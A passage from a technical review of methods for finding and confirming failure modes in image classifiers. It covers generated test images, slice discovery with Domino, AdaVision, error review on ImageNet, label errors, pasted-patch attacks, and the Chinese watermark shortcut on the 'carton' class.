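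To check the failure on photographs, Metzen and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and picked the 16 that best fitted the prompt. VGG16 and a ResNet-50 each labelled eight of them "snowplow", and ConvNeXt-B did so for six. The failure seems to be real, and it may be more common in photographs than in generated pictures. But ConvNeXt-B's rate rose from 1% on generated pictures to 38% on photographs, so the generated pictures did not predict its behaviour. The check also lacked a comparison set of ordinary minivan photographs.

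The prompt may also misdescribe what the classifier fails on, because the generated images may not match it. Many images meant to show the minivan's rear showed its side instead. Another prompt included people in the background, but the images often had none, and "lightning" mostly produced good lighting in Stable Diffusion's images.

Metzen and colleagues tried different settings on classifiers with injected faults, and found that PromptAttack worked nearly as well with crude pictures made in five denoising steps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two later versions, which let an object's colour leak into the background. Following the prompt evidently matters more than realism for this kind of test.

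They also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, for a known and degrading error: scoring "ape" above "homo" for pictures of people. They compared only these two scores. One network made this error on up to 25% of the pictures generated from a prompt for old African men with long hair, although it scored most other groups correctly. These pictures closely resembled one another, so the failure may affect a narrower group than the prompt describes. Another network's error rates were highest for different groups, mainly young Arab women.

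PromptAttack has the same limitation as fog and blur tests, because someone has to list the colours and backgrounds to try. It can still find failures in combinations that few people would have thought to test, such as a small orange minivan seen from behind. Wiles and colleagues' approach needs no list but covers less, and Metzen and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using even fewer pictures. Its method varies several features at once, following a statistical experimental design, and then uses analysis of variance to estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's errors. In simple computer-drawn scenes, this identified the injected faults. But the analysis considers features one at a time, so it could easily miss a failure like the minivan's, which occurs only when several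 features are combined. The diagnosis also didn't help much with repair. Training on 3,000 pictures chosen to address the faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but training on 3,000 pictures drawn at random from all combinations raised it to 82.4%.

### Agents that choose their own tests

More recent searches let a language model decide what to generate. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* introduces MAIA, an agent that writes short programs to generate pictures, run the network on them and collect the results. In a preliminary demonstration, MAIA looked for biases in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet by investigating whether the pictures that scored highly for a class matched its label.

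The agent that Li and colleagues built in 2025 also tests its own conclusions. After it settles on a feature, a separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. If the two groups of images don't score differently enough, the agent uses the results to continue its experiments. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

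Li and colleagues also tested how the agent handles errors by the image generator. They replaced half of the agent's prompts with blank ones, so that the pictures were unrelated to the experiment. The agent noticed in 80% of these trials and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures. A subtler error, such as a bee in place of a fly, would presumably be harder to notice.

They checked five findings on real photographs with and without the feature. The table shows average scores for CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, which use different scales.

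| Network and concept | Feature | Generated, with and without | Photographs, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | Not stated with the scores | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Angled or rear view | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
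| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in photographs, which is better support than Wiles and colleagues got from their first 60 photographs of flies. The sizes of the differences are much less consistent, as the one for wine glasses almost disappears and the one for bikers grows fivefold. Neither network is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so these results don't show how well the agent would do on a ResNet-50.

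Other programs use a model to check the pictures. *SafeFix* uses visual question-answering models to check whether each generated picture shows the requested feature and still belongs to the right class, and discards any picture that fails a check. This is much cheaper than having people check the pictures. But if the checking model makes the same mistake as the classifier, it will discard the pictures that reveal the mistake, and the classifier will seem better than it is.

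Some of this work has since moved from testing classifiers to testing the question-answering models themselves. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a questioner, by trial and error, to ask questions about images that make such a model answer incorrectly. The questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and its questions became more complex during training. Another model judges the answers, so a wrong judgment can reward the questioner for a failure that did not happen.

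## Finding failures in real photographs

When a classifier fails on a real photograph, the tester doesn't have to check whether a generator drew the wrong animal or whether the classifier is reacting to something odd in generated pictures. But the search can find only failures on photographs that already exist, and someone still has to supply the correct labels. Sets that already have labels, such as ImageNet's validation set, therefore take the least work to search.

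### Sorting errors into slices

A slice discovery method finds groups of labelled images that look alike and that the classifier often gets wrong. A person or another program then describes each group. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known methods.

First, CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP gives an image an embedding close to those of phrases that describe it, so images with similar content have similar embeddings.

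The second step forms the slices. Domino assumes that each slice has its own typical region among the embeddings, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predicted labels. A fitting procedure adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its label, ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction and Sⱼ slice j. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance. With γ at 0, the program groups images only by appearance. A large γ produces slices in which most images share the same kind of error, such as brooms classified as "mop", but may have little else in common.

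In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which leaves what sets the slice apart from other pictures of that class. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

In benchmarks with known slices, Domino recovered 36% of 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security, because a classifier may also fail on slices that the tool misses. Konforti and colleagues object that the description of a slice comes from CLIP, which has no access to how the classifier reached its answer, so the description may be of something that the classifier doesn't use.

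### Why a group of errors may not be a failure mode

A slice shows what some of the failing images have in common. A failure mode requires a raised error rate, and for images of one class the two are related by

P(error | z) / P(error) = P(z | error) / P(z)

where z is the description. Suppose 60% of the bananas that a classifier gets wrong are in kitchens. If 20% of all the banana photographs show kitchens, the error rate in kitchens is three times the average. If 60% of them do, kitchens make no difference. Someone who looks only at the errors can estimate P(z | error) but not P(z), so they can't tell these cases apart.

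This problem is worse on ImageNet because each class has only 50 validation images, and a strong classifier might get five or six of them wrong. If a program sorts those 50 images into five slices, each slice has about one error, and the description of the slice can include almost anything in that one picture.

In Johnson and colleagues' study of COCO photographs, about a quarter of the descriptions that people based on Domino's slices were wrong, as were half of those based on PlaneSpot's. To check a description, the researchers had CLIP rank other photographs by how well they matched it, then picked out up to 40 that did match. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same class. They kept only the 136 of 180 descriptions for which they found at least 15 matching photographs.

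With samples this small, some descriptions will pass by luck. If the network is 70% accurate on a class and the description makes no difference, its accuracy on 15 photographs will still be lower by the required margin of more than 20 points about 5% of the time. Descriptions based on random errors passed far more often than that, so people evidently can learn something even from unsorted errors.

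The participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors. They thought their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 for the random errors, but descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. Some slices were clear. For one of them, all three people who saw it wrote that the network misses broccoli on pizza.

Several participants asked to see more images, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to find out how good a description was. Johnson and colleagues recommend building tools that let people do this, especially tools that look for photographs contradicting a hypothesis.

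### AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaVision, a tool that shows the tester new photographs at every step, drawn from the roughly five billion web images in LAION-5B. The tester types a description such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and CLIP retrieves the images whose embeddings are closest to the description's. The classifier under test labels these images, and the tester marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. Because the tester acts as the test oracle, the images need no labels beforehand.

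The next search combines the description with images already marked. AdaVision draws up to three of them at random, giving each a weight of

1 − y·s

where s is the classifier's confidence in its answer, and y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. An image that the classifier got wrong with a confidence of 0.9 has a weight of 1.9, and one that it got right with the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so the tool is 19 times as likely to draw the failure. It mixes the embeddings of the chosen images into one, qᵢ, and then finds a point between that and the embedding of the description, qₜ:

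q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] qᵢ + [sin(λα) / sin α] qₜ

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search looks for images that match the words when λ is near 1, and for images like the earlier failures when λ is near 0. Each round therefore tends to move towards images that the classifier gets wrong. A small program is also trained on the tester's marks and ranks likely failures first.

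Once a group has produced enough failures, AdaVision uses GPT-3, a language model, to suggest other groups. It prompts GPT-3 for such things as unexpected places to see a banana, then prompts it again with the groups that have failed most often so far. The tester chooses which suggestions to try.

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and companies who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related subject. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer with 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, on bananas or brooms, two classes on which it was about 90% accurate. The others tested an object detector or a program that writes captions. Each person did one 15-to-20-minute round with the full tool and another with a plain CLIP search, in random order and on different classes. For the classifier, an answer counted as a failure only if it named something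 that wasn't in the picture.

People found almost twice as many failures with the full tool. The preprint version, *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), adds that 28 of the 40 participants found at least one "bug" using the full tool, compared with 16 using the plain search. For the classifier, however, a bug meant any description that had produced ten failures, regardless of how many images the classifier got right. A search that favors images similar to its earlier failures can find ten even in a group with an ordinary error rate. The user study therefore shows that AdaVision finds failing cases quickly, but showing that those cases belong to failure modes required a separate experiment.

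### Failure rates on new photographs

In that experiment, Gao and colleagues took 30 descriptions from AdaVision sessions on ViT-H/14, five for each of six classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. One of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles. For each description, the team retrieved new images from LAION-5B using only its text, skipped any that didn't fit, and checked the classifier's answers on the first 50 that did. They did the same for descriptions from two versions of Domino, one that wrote captions with BERT, a language model, and one that used OFA, a captioning model.

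| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The percentages are average failure rates. The researchers describe AdaVision's rates as two to three times Domino's, and the exact ratios range from 2.2 to 3.9. Because the new images came only from the written descriptions of the groups, this is good evidence that most of the gain comes from the groups themselves and not from a few hand-picked pictures. Nobody had tested the ResNet-50 with AdaVision, so its 56.9% failure rate also shows that the two networks share many of these failures.

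The ResNet-50's failure rate is also far above the 4% to 6% that Wiles and colleagues found for generated images of flies on flowers and crayfish in nets, although their rule for counting failures was more lenient.

Domino's figures exclude its unusable descriptions. About 62% of the descriptions written with BERT and 33% of those written with OFA made no sense (for example, "a photo of skiing at sandal") or didn't mention the right object. Some sensible descriptions also failed the check. ViT-H/14 got only 10% of images wrong for "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", although Domino had found that description by grouping the model's errors.

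The comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage. Domino had only the 50 validation images of each class to work with, while AdaVision had a person's help for 20 minutes and a collection of billions of images. The researchers also tested both methods' descriptions on images from that collection. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Domino's way of grouping images is at fault. For ViT-H/14, Domino's usable descriptions still had about six times the failure rate of a plain "photo of" prompt, although the images closest to such a prompt are probably unusually easy to classify.

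Many of the 30 groups are everyday scenes, such as lemon tea or a banana next to a smoothie. ViT-H/14 often labelled lemons next to tea "consomme", and it tended to predict a microwave for any kitchen countertop. But about a quarter of the groups involve clip art, toys, ornaments or people flying on brooms. A clip-art lemon is a valid test image because most people would recognise it, but it may not matter to someone who plans to use the classifier on photographs of fruit. Gao and colleagues report averages over all 30 groups, so it is unclear how much the unusual ones contribute.

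AdaVision also depends on what CLIP can find. The researchers note that searches get worse as descriptions become more complex, particularly when they specify how objects relate to one another. If CLIP doesn't recognise the banana in an image, a search for bananas is unlikely to return that image, so AdaVision probably misses some failures that CLIP shares with the classifier.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the image collection used in the study, in December 2023 after researchers found that it contained links to child sexual abuse material. It released a cleaned version in August 2024. Testers can still repeat the method, because the removed links were a tiny fraction of the total and Gao and colleagues say that any large unlabelled collection would do. Reproducing the exact searches would be harder, because the collection is a list of web addresses, some of which stop working every year, and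 a tester would need a searchable index of the remaining images.

### Training on the photographs found

Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images, 20 from each of the 30 groups. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 images retrieved with a generic description of the same six classes. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

| Test images | Before | Generic images | AdaVision images |
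|---|---|---|---|
| New LAION-5B images from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Google images from the 30 groups | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other difficult groups, same six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Five other ImageNet-style test sets, same six classes | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet validation set, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The generic images alone gave more than half of the improvement on the 30 groups, so much of the problem may have been that ViT-H/14 had seen too few ordinary web pictures of these objects. The AdaVision images added another 8.7 points. They added nearly as much on images from Google, so the network did not simply learn the peculiarities of LAION-5B.

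Fixing a failure can also create a new shortcut. If the network learned to predict "banana" for every kitchen countertop, it would do better on the failing group and worse on microwaves. The researchers checked 19 contrasting groups, such as microwaves in kitchens and witches with cauldrons, and accuracy on these stayed at about 91%.

### Reading every mistake

One can also examine every error individually instead of searching for groups. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights and 89.5% top-1 accuracy. They used 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had listed every acceptable label they could find. The network made 676 mistakes by these lists, whereas it would have made roughly 2,100 on that many images by the original labels.

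Five of the researchers reviewed these 676 images. They read the class definitions, compared other images from the same class and sometimes searched the web. In one case, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and confirmed that a yellow car was one of its taxis, as the network had predicted. In another, the label was "bee", but the network had correctly predicted "fly" because the insect was a bee-fly, which is a type of fly.

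The reviewers removed 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, because the network's answer was acceptable, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong. They could see the network's answer and its confidence, which may have made them more inclined to accept that answer. They sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four types.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
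| An object outside the 1,000 classes that resembles one of them | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| An answer suggested by the surroundings | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse, but no computer, labelled "desktop computer" |
| An untypical example of its class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

Some confusions between similar classes may involve images with no clearly correct label. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists examined ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with another class.

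The reviewers rated 155 of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning that anyone who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the network labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". In another, it labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors "shovel". The ten most similar training photographs all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set stood upright. This suggests that the network used the upright position and outdoor setting as a shortcut, but the reviewers inferred this from the pictures and did not test it by altering them.

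The mistakes hardly form groups. Most pairs of confused classes occurred only once or twice, and the two most common pairs, both of similar animals, occurred five times each. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that collecting more data for a few classes would not fix many of the mistakes. Counting pairs of classes would miss groups that cut across classes, such as objects in unusual positions, but a slice discovery method would have little data for finding them, with only 378 errors spread over 1,000 classes.

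The researchers did find one group of failures caused by the training data, which contains copies of 797 validation images, each with a different label. A ResNet-50 had 26.9% top-1 accuracy on these images. When the researchers trained the network again without the copies, its accuracy on the 797 images rose to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The network had evidently memorised some of the conflicting labels. Accuracy probably remained low because many of these images are also ambiguous.

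The researchers repeated the review for Greedy Soups, a network with 90.9% top-1 accuracy. Of its 198 previously unreviewed answers, 92 were acceptable or were for images with faulty labels. In total, it made 249 real mistakes. On a subset of 1,000 images, Greedy Soups scored 98.6% and ViT-3B 97.8%, compared with 97.4% for the best human labeller. The labeller was still slightly better on objects but clearly worse on animals.

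To track the worst errors, Vasudevan and colleagues collected ImageNet-M, a set of 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks made major mistakes. The set was chosen so that ViT-3B gets none of them right. Greedy Soups gets 19, and a fine-tuned CoCa, which played no part in choosing the images, gets 42. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet from 2012, get between 10 and 25. So the set consists partly of images that happened to be hard for the networks used to choose them, rather than simply the hardest images for every network.

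### Label errors among the failures

Reviewing a classifier's recorded mistakes can't reveal cases where it repeats a wrong label, because those count as correct. Relabelling every image can reveal them, and Kisel and colleagues did this for the validation images of 625 classes before their group extended the work to the whole set. On the 625 classes, EVA-02 scored 90.13% with the old labels and 90.04% with the new ones, but it was right by both sets of labels on only 84.37% of the images. On another 5.8%, about 1,800 photographs, it matched the old label but the annotators rejected its answer. It had presumably learned ImageNet's labelling habits from the training images.

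The new labels are also open to revision. When GPT-4o's answers differed from them on difficult images, the annotators rechecked the images and adopted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

Recorded errors also contain far more wrong labels than the dataset as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures this by running 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and checking the images they get wrong against the complete relabelling. If a share f of all images fail, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, and c is the share of the wrongly labelled images that fail, then the share of wrong labels among the failures is

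θ = πc / f

One ResNet-50 fails on about a quarter of the images. Labels are wrong for 11.1% of the whole set and 28% of these failures, so c must be about 63%. All 66 classifiers fail on only 3.8% of the images, and 61% of those have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object, with none of the 66 classifiers predicting anything that is in the image.

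A slice discovery method that groups a ResNet-50's validation errors is therefore partly grouping the annotators' mistakes. Those mistakes may account for an even larger share of a more accurate classifier's errors. Finding a slice of mislabelled images is useful, but the remedy is to correct the labels rather than change the classifier.

Human review can prevent most mislabeled images from being counted as classifier failures. ImageNet-Hard was built from images that CLIP could not classify correctly in any of 324 crops, and 32% of those from ImageNet's validation set have no correct label. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected the ones that clearly showed a single object. One annotator checked 200 of its images and judged the label wrong in 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to decide, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. In AdaVision,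 the tester also looks at a picture before counting it as a failure.

The new labels can also reveal failure modes directly. In their complete relabelling, Volkov and colleagues marked pictures in which the object is a toy, a drawing or another imitation. All ten models they tested were less accurate on the 410 such pictures with a single label than on single-label images in general. EfficientNetV2 fell from 88.8% to 79.0%, too large a drop to be chance, and EVA-02 fell from 91.5% to 87.3%. This agrees with AdaVision's findings on toy bananas and clip-art lemons, but here the error rates come from a fixed set of images that nobody chose for being difficult. The annotators also marked objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture. EfficientNetV2 was 6.7 points less accurate on these, while EVA-02 was 3.9 points more accurate, so not every network has this weakness.

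## Confirming a shortcut by changing one thing in the image

The hammer that ViT-3B labelled "shovel" stood upright outdoors, like the shovels in the most similar training photographs. To find out whether its position caused the error, a tester could edit the photograph so that the hammer lies flat, change nothing else, and run the classifier again. If the label changed to "hammer", the position mattered in that photograph, and repeating the edit on many photographs would show how often it matters. This method, called an intervention, changes only the suspected feature, whereas photographs chosen for comparison would probably differ in several other features too.

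Adding a feature is usually easier than removing one, because a tester can paste a picture of almost anything onto a photograph, while removing an object requires filling in what was behind it. But pasting always changes other things too. A traffic light pasted next to a bee adds sharp edges, makes the photograph look odd, and may cover a wing. To test whether these side effects cause the error, the tester can paste a control patch with the same size and position but different contents, such as a mailbox. If the mailbox causes the same error as often as the traffic light does, the traffic light itself isn't the cause.

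### From a generated patch to a real traffic light

The tester also needs some idea of what to paste. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, got their ideas from a generator. Like Dunn and colleagues, they adjusted the activations inside BigGAN until a classifier failed. In their main version, however, BigGAN produces only a small square patch, a sixteenth of the picture, and the same patch has to work on many photographs. The program looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

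average over x, t and l of [−log f_target(A(x, δ, t, l))] + R

Here A is photograph x with the patch pasted at a random place l, after the patch has been given a random distortion t, such as a blur or a rotation. f_target is the classifier's confidence in the chosen wrong class, and R is a penalty for fine-grained noise. Because the program doesn't control the photograph, the place or the distortion, it has to find a pattern that works in more than one picture. In the search for EfficientNet's failures, by contrast, each picture could have failed for a different reason.

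Patches designed to make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured balls. This suggested that adding coloured balls to a picture of a bee would cause the error, but the patches might have worked through some hidden pattern that BigGAN had added along with the balls. The researchers therefore tested a real object with the same feature, a traffic light. The classifier labelled one photograph a bee with 55% confidence. After a picture of a traffic light was pasted in, it labelled the photograph a fly with 97% confidence. Similarly, the patches for Indian elephants suggested that adding something blue would make the classifier label them African elephants, and pasting in a blue object did so.

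A photograph of a traffic light doesn't contain BigGAN's hidden patterns, so these results support the descriptions. They don't provide a success rate, because Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most attacks and report confidences only for the six photographs, out of 50 in each source class, in which confidence in the wrong class rose most. The following year, they acknowledged that one of their four attacks, meant to turn traffic lights into flies, did not work.

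The researchers report controls for the generated patches but not for the pasted objects. When they pasted in a shrunken photograph of the target class, the classifier's average confidence in that class was 0.0024. With a piece cut from the middle of such a photograph, it was 0.0018. The generated patches therefore didn't work merely by showing a little of the target. The best ten of 100 patches gave an average confidence of 0.31 even when the researchers printed them and photographed them next to objects such as a banana or a toaster. A control for the bee would be to paste in another object of the same size, without coloured lights.

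### Success rates over 5,000 pairs of classes

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the choice of objects. Their program generates ten patches for a pair of classes, then compares them with 265,457 natural images by the activations they produce in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It takes the 300 most similar images, leaving out any for which the target is among the classifier's ten most confident classes. It pastes each one at random places into the 50 validation photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that work best. The success rate of a patch is

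(share of patched photographs labelled as the target) − (share of the same photographs labelled as the target without the patch)

The subtraction removes errors that the classifier would have made anyway.

The researchers ran this for each of the 1,000 classes, paired with each of the five classes that the network most often confuses with it, which gave 50,000 patches. Of these patches, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%, and the best patch reached that rate for about a fifth of the pairs. Some patches are easy to describe. Patches of cats make the network label envelopes as cartons, presumably because cats sit in boxes, and patches of young children make it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Others are stranger, such as patches of red and orange cars that make it answer "fiddler crab".

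As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and selected the best in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached a success rate of 50%. Patches showing an unrelated object, such as a cat, reached that rate about two-thirds as often, which is high because they shouldn't work at all. But this control doesn't show how often randomly chosen patches would succeed after the same selection. With only 50 validation photographs per class, the program must also have selected and scored the patches on the same photographs, which makes the rates somewhat too high.

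The method rarely worked between unrelated classes. In 100 attempts to get clothing classified as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 patches reached 50%. Pasted objects seem to change the classification mostly when the classifier was already close to choosing the other class.

### The watermark on the cartons

The best-documented natural shortcut in ImageNet involves the class "carton", a cardboard box. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of the class's training photographs have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Maps of the pixels that most affected a ResNet-50's answer highlighted the watermark. None of the 50 validation photographs of cartons has one, and the network gets only 48% of them right, compared with 76% across all classes.

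According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), other researchers had earlier found the shortcut in VGG16 with a method called SpRAy. SpRAy maps the influential pixels in each picture of a class and groups similar maps, so a group of cartons whose maps all highlight the writing stands out even if nobody was looking for writing.

To test the suspicion, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W. They printed the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in half-transparent white characters, across the middle of all 50,000 validation photographs. The original and altered versions of each photograph differ only in the watermark. The table shows six of the 19 networks in their main comparison. The last column gives how many more of the 50 carton photographs each network gets right when the watermark is added.

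| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost with watermark | Rise in average confidence in "carton" (points) | Extra cartons right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 26.7 | 7.56 | 20 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 8.7 | 1.20 | 17 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 6.2 | 0.82 | 17 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE | 86.9% | 3.5 | 0.43 | 15 |
| ViT-H/14, SWAG, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 3.1 | 0.35 | 9 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 76.5% | 4.4 | 0.01 | 6 |

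Unlike the failing images from EfficientNet, this test gives an error rate, and anyone can run it on a network that wasn't used to find the fault. The 19 networks lost an average of 10.7 points.

That loss can include errors that the shortcut didn't cause. The ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average confidence in "carton" rose by only 7.56 points, so most of its new errors were probably predictions of other classes. CLIP's confidence in "carton" hardly rose. Writing across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object, which could lower accuracy even in a network that had never seen a carton.

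### Other scripts as control patches

Text in other scripts covers about as much of the image as the factory watermarks do, without resembling them. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives results for the ResNet-50 with seven different texts.

| Text | Points lost, all classes | Extra cartons right, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 | 20 |
| Korean | 12.3 | 17 |
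| Chinese, the numbers one to six | 6.1 | 11 |
| Japanese | 2.7 | 9 |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 | 4 |
| English, the letters a to l | 5.5 | 2 |
| Arabic | 7.8 | 2 |

The English letters and the Arabic text lowered the network's accuracy by 5.5 to 7.8 points but raised its carton count by only two. The Chinese numbers lowered accuracy by about as much and raised the carton count by 11. So any text lowers accuracy, but East Asian characters also push the network towards "carton", as expected if it learned the shortcut. This makes the carton count a more specific measure of the shortcut than accuracy. CLIP's gain of six cartons is weak evidence of a shortcut, since an English word raised the ResNet-50's count by four. CLIP may still have learned one, because Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on cartons in LAION, which supplied the training data for some versions of CLIP.

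"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" concludes that the presence of a watermark matters more than its content. Its figures only partly support this, because one Chinese text reduced accuracy more than four times as much as the other. The paper suggests that complex characters look more like the original watermarks. The text for ImageNet-W was chosen partly because it had the largest effect.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested which other classes respond to the writing. They added seven random characters at random places to 998 ImageNet pictures, using Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and numerals in turn, and ran 20 pretrained networks on them. For each class, they calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random picture with a watermark scores higher for that class than a random picture without one. An AUC of 0.5 means the watermark makes no difference, and 1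 means pictures with a watermark always score higher.

The classes that responded most to Latin, Hindi or numerals were naturally connected with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", but those that responded most to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", besides "carton", which have no such connection. In GoogLeNet, an older network, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese characters. This sensitivity may explain which classes the ResNet-50 predicted in its other errors, although a class can have a high AUC without ever becoming the predicted label. For example, if the watermark raised all the scores equally, the confidences would stay the same.

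A natural fault such as the watermark can be much weaker than an implanted trojan. The pasted trojan triggers in the 2023 benchmark produced the chosen label at least 82% of the time, while the watermark raised the average confidence in "carton" to less than 8% even in the ResNet-50, the most affected network in the main comparison. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) expect such a difference because a natural artefact almost always appears with the real object, so the network learns both, while a trojan's trigger has to override everything else in the picture.

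### Repairing one shortcut and checking the others

If the network learned to use the watermark because the watermark predicted the label "carton", adding watermarks to training pictures of all kinds should remove that link. Li and colleagues did this, using random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters as watermarks and retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. For two other known shortcuts, they changed the textures or swapped the backgrounds in training pictures. They then tested every version of the network on all three shortcuts. Except for the carton results, the figures in the table are points of accuracy lost when the cue changes.

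| Training pictures | Watermark | Extra cartons right, of 50 | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 15 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| With random watermarks | 5.8 | 7 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| With changed textures | 25.9 | 18 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| With swapped backgrounds | 25.0 | 18 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, with separate last layers | 6.2 | 5 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Training on the watermarked pictures removed about three-quarters of the loss. This further supports the diagnosis, though the network may also have become better at recognising objects behind any kind of writing.

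Li and colleagues compare the rest of the table to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. For example, training on changed textures made the network rely slightly more on backgrounds and watermarks. These side effects are small on ImageNet. The carton count rose by three photographs, from 15 to 18, and the background figures differ by half a point or less.

The effect is much clearer in UrbanCars, a dataset the researchers built by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. An ordinary network lost about 15 points of accuracy when only the background didn't match the car. A network repaired using labels for the object but not for the background lost 60 points, because it had stopped relying on the object and relied more on the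 background. A tester who checked only the object shortcut would have concluded that the repair had worked.

The last row of the ImageNet table shows results for the researchers' own remedy. They train a separate last layer for each kind of edited picture and one for ordinary pictures. Another layer estimates which kind of picture the model has been given and weights the other layers' answers accordingly. This avoids the side effects but works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

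### Feeders without hummingbirds

Another way to test a shortcut is to keep the suspected feature and remove the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes and then tested 100 features this way, using real photographs.

The search begins with the network's second-to-last layer, which turns picture x into a list of numbers φ(x), 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50. The score for class k is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight for that class, plus a constant. Write ψ(x) for the list of weighted numbers. Among the training pictures of hummingbirds, ψ varies, because some show a bird in flight and others a bird at a feeder. Principal component analysis finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in which ψ varies most, each at right angles to the others. If ψ̄ is the average list for the class and **1** is a list of ones, the contribution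 of direction l to the score is

α_l(x) = ⟨**1**, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v_l⟩

The contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class score. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponds to bird feeders, which appear in about 15% of the class's training pictures.

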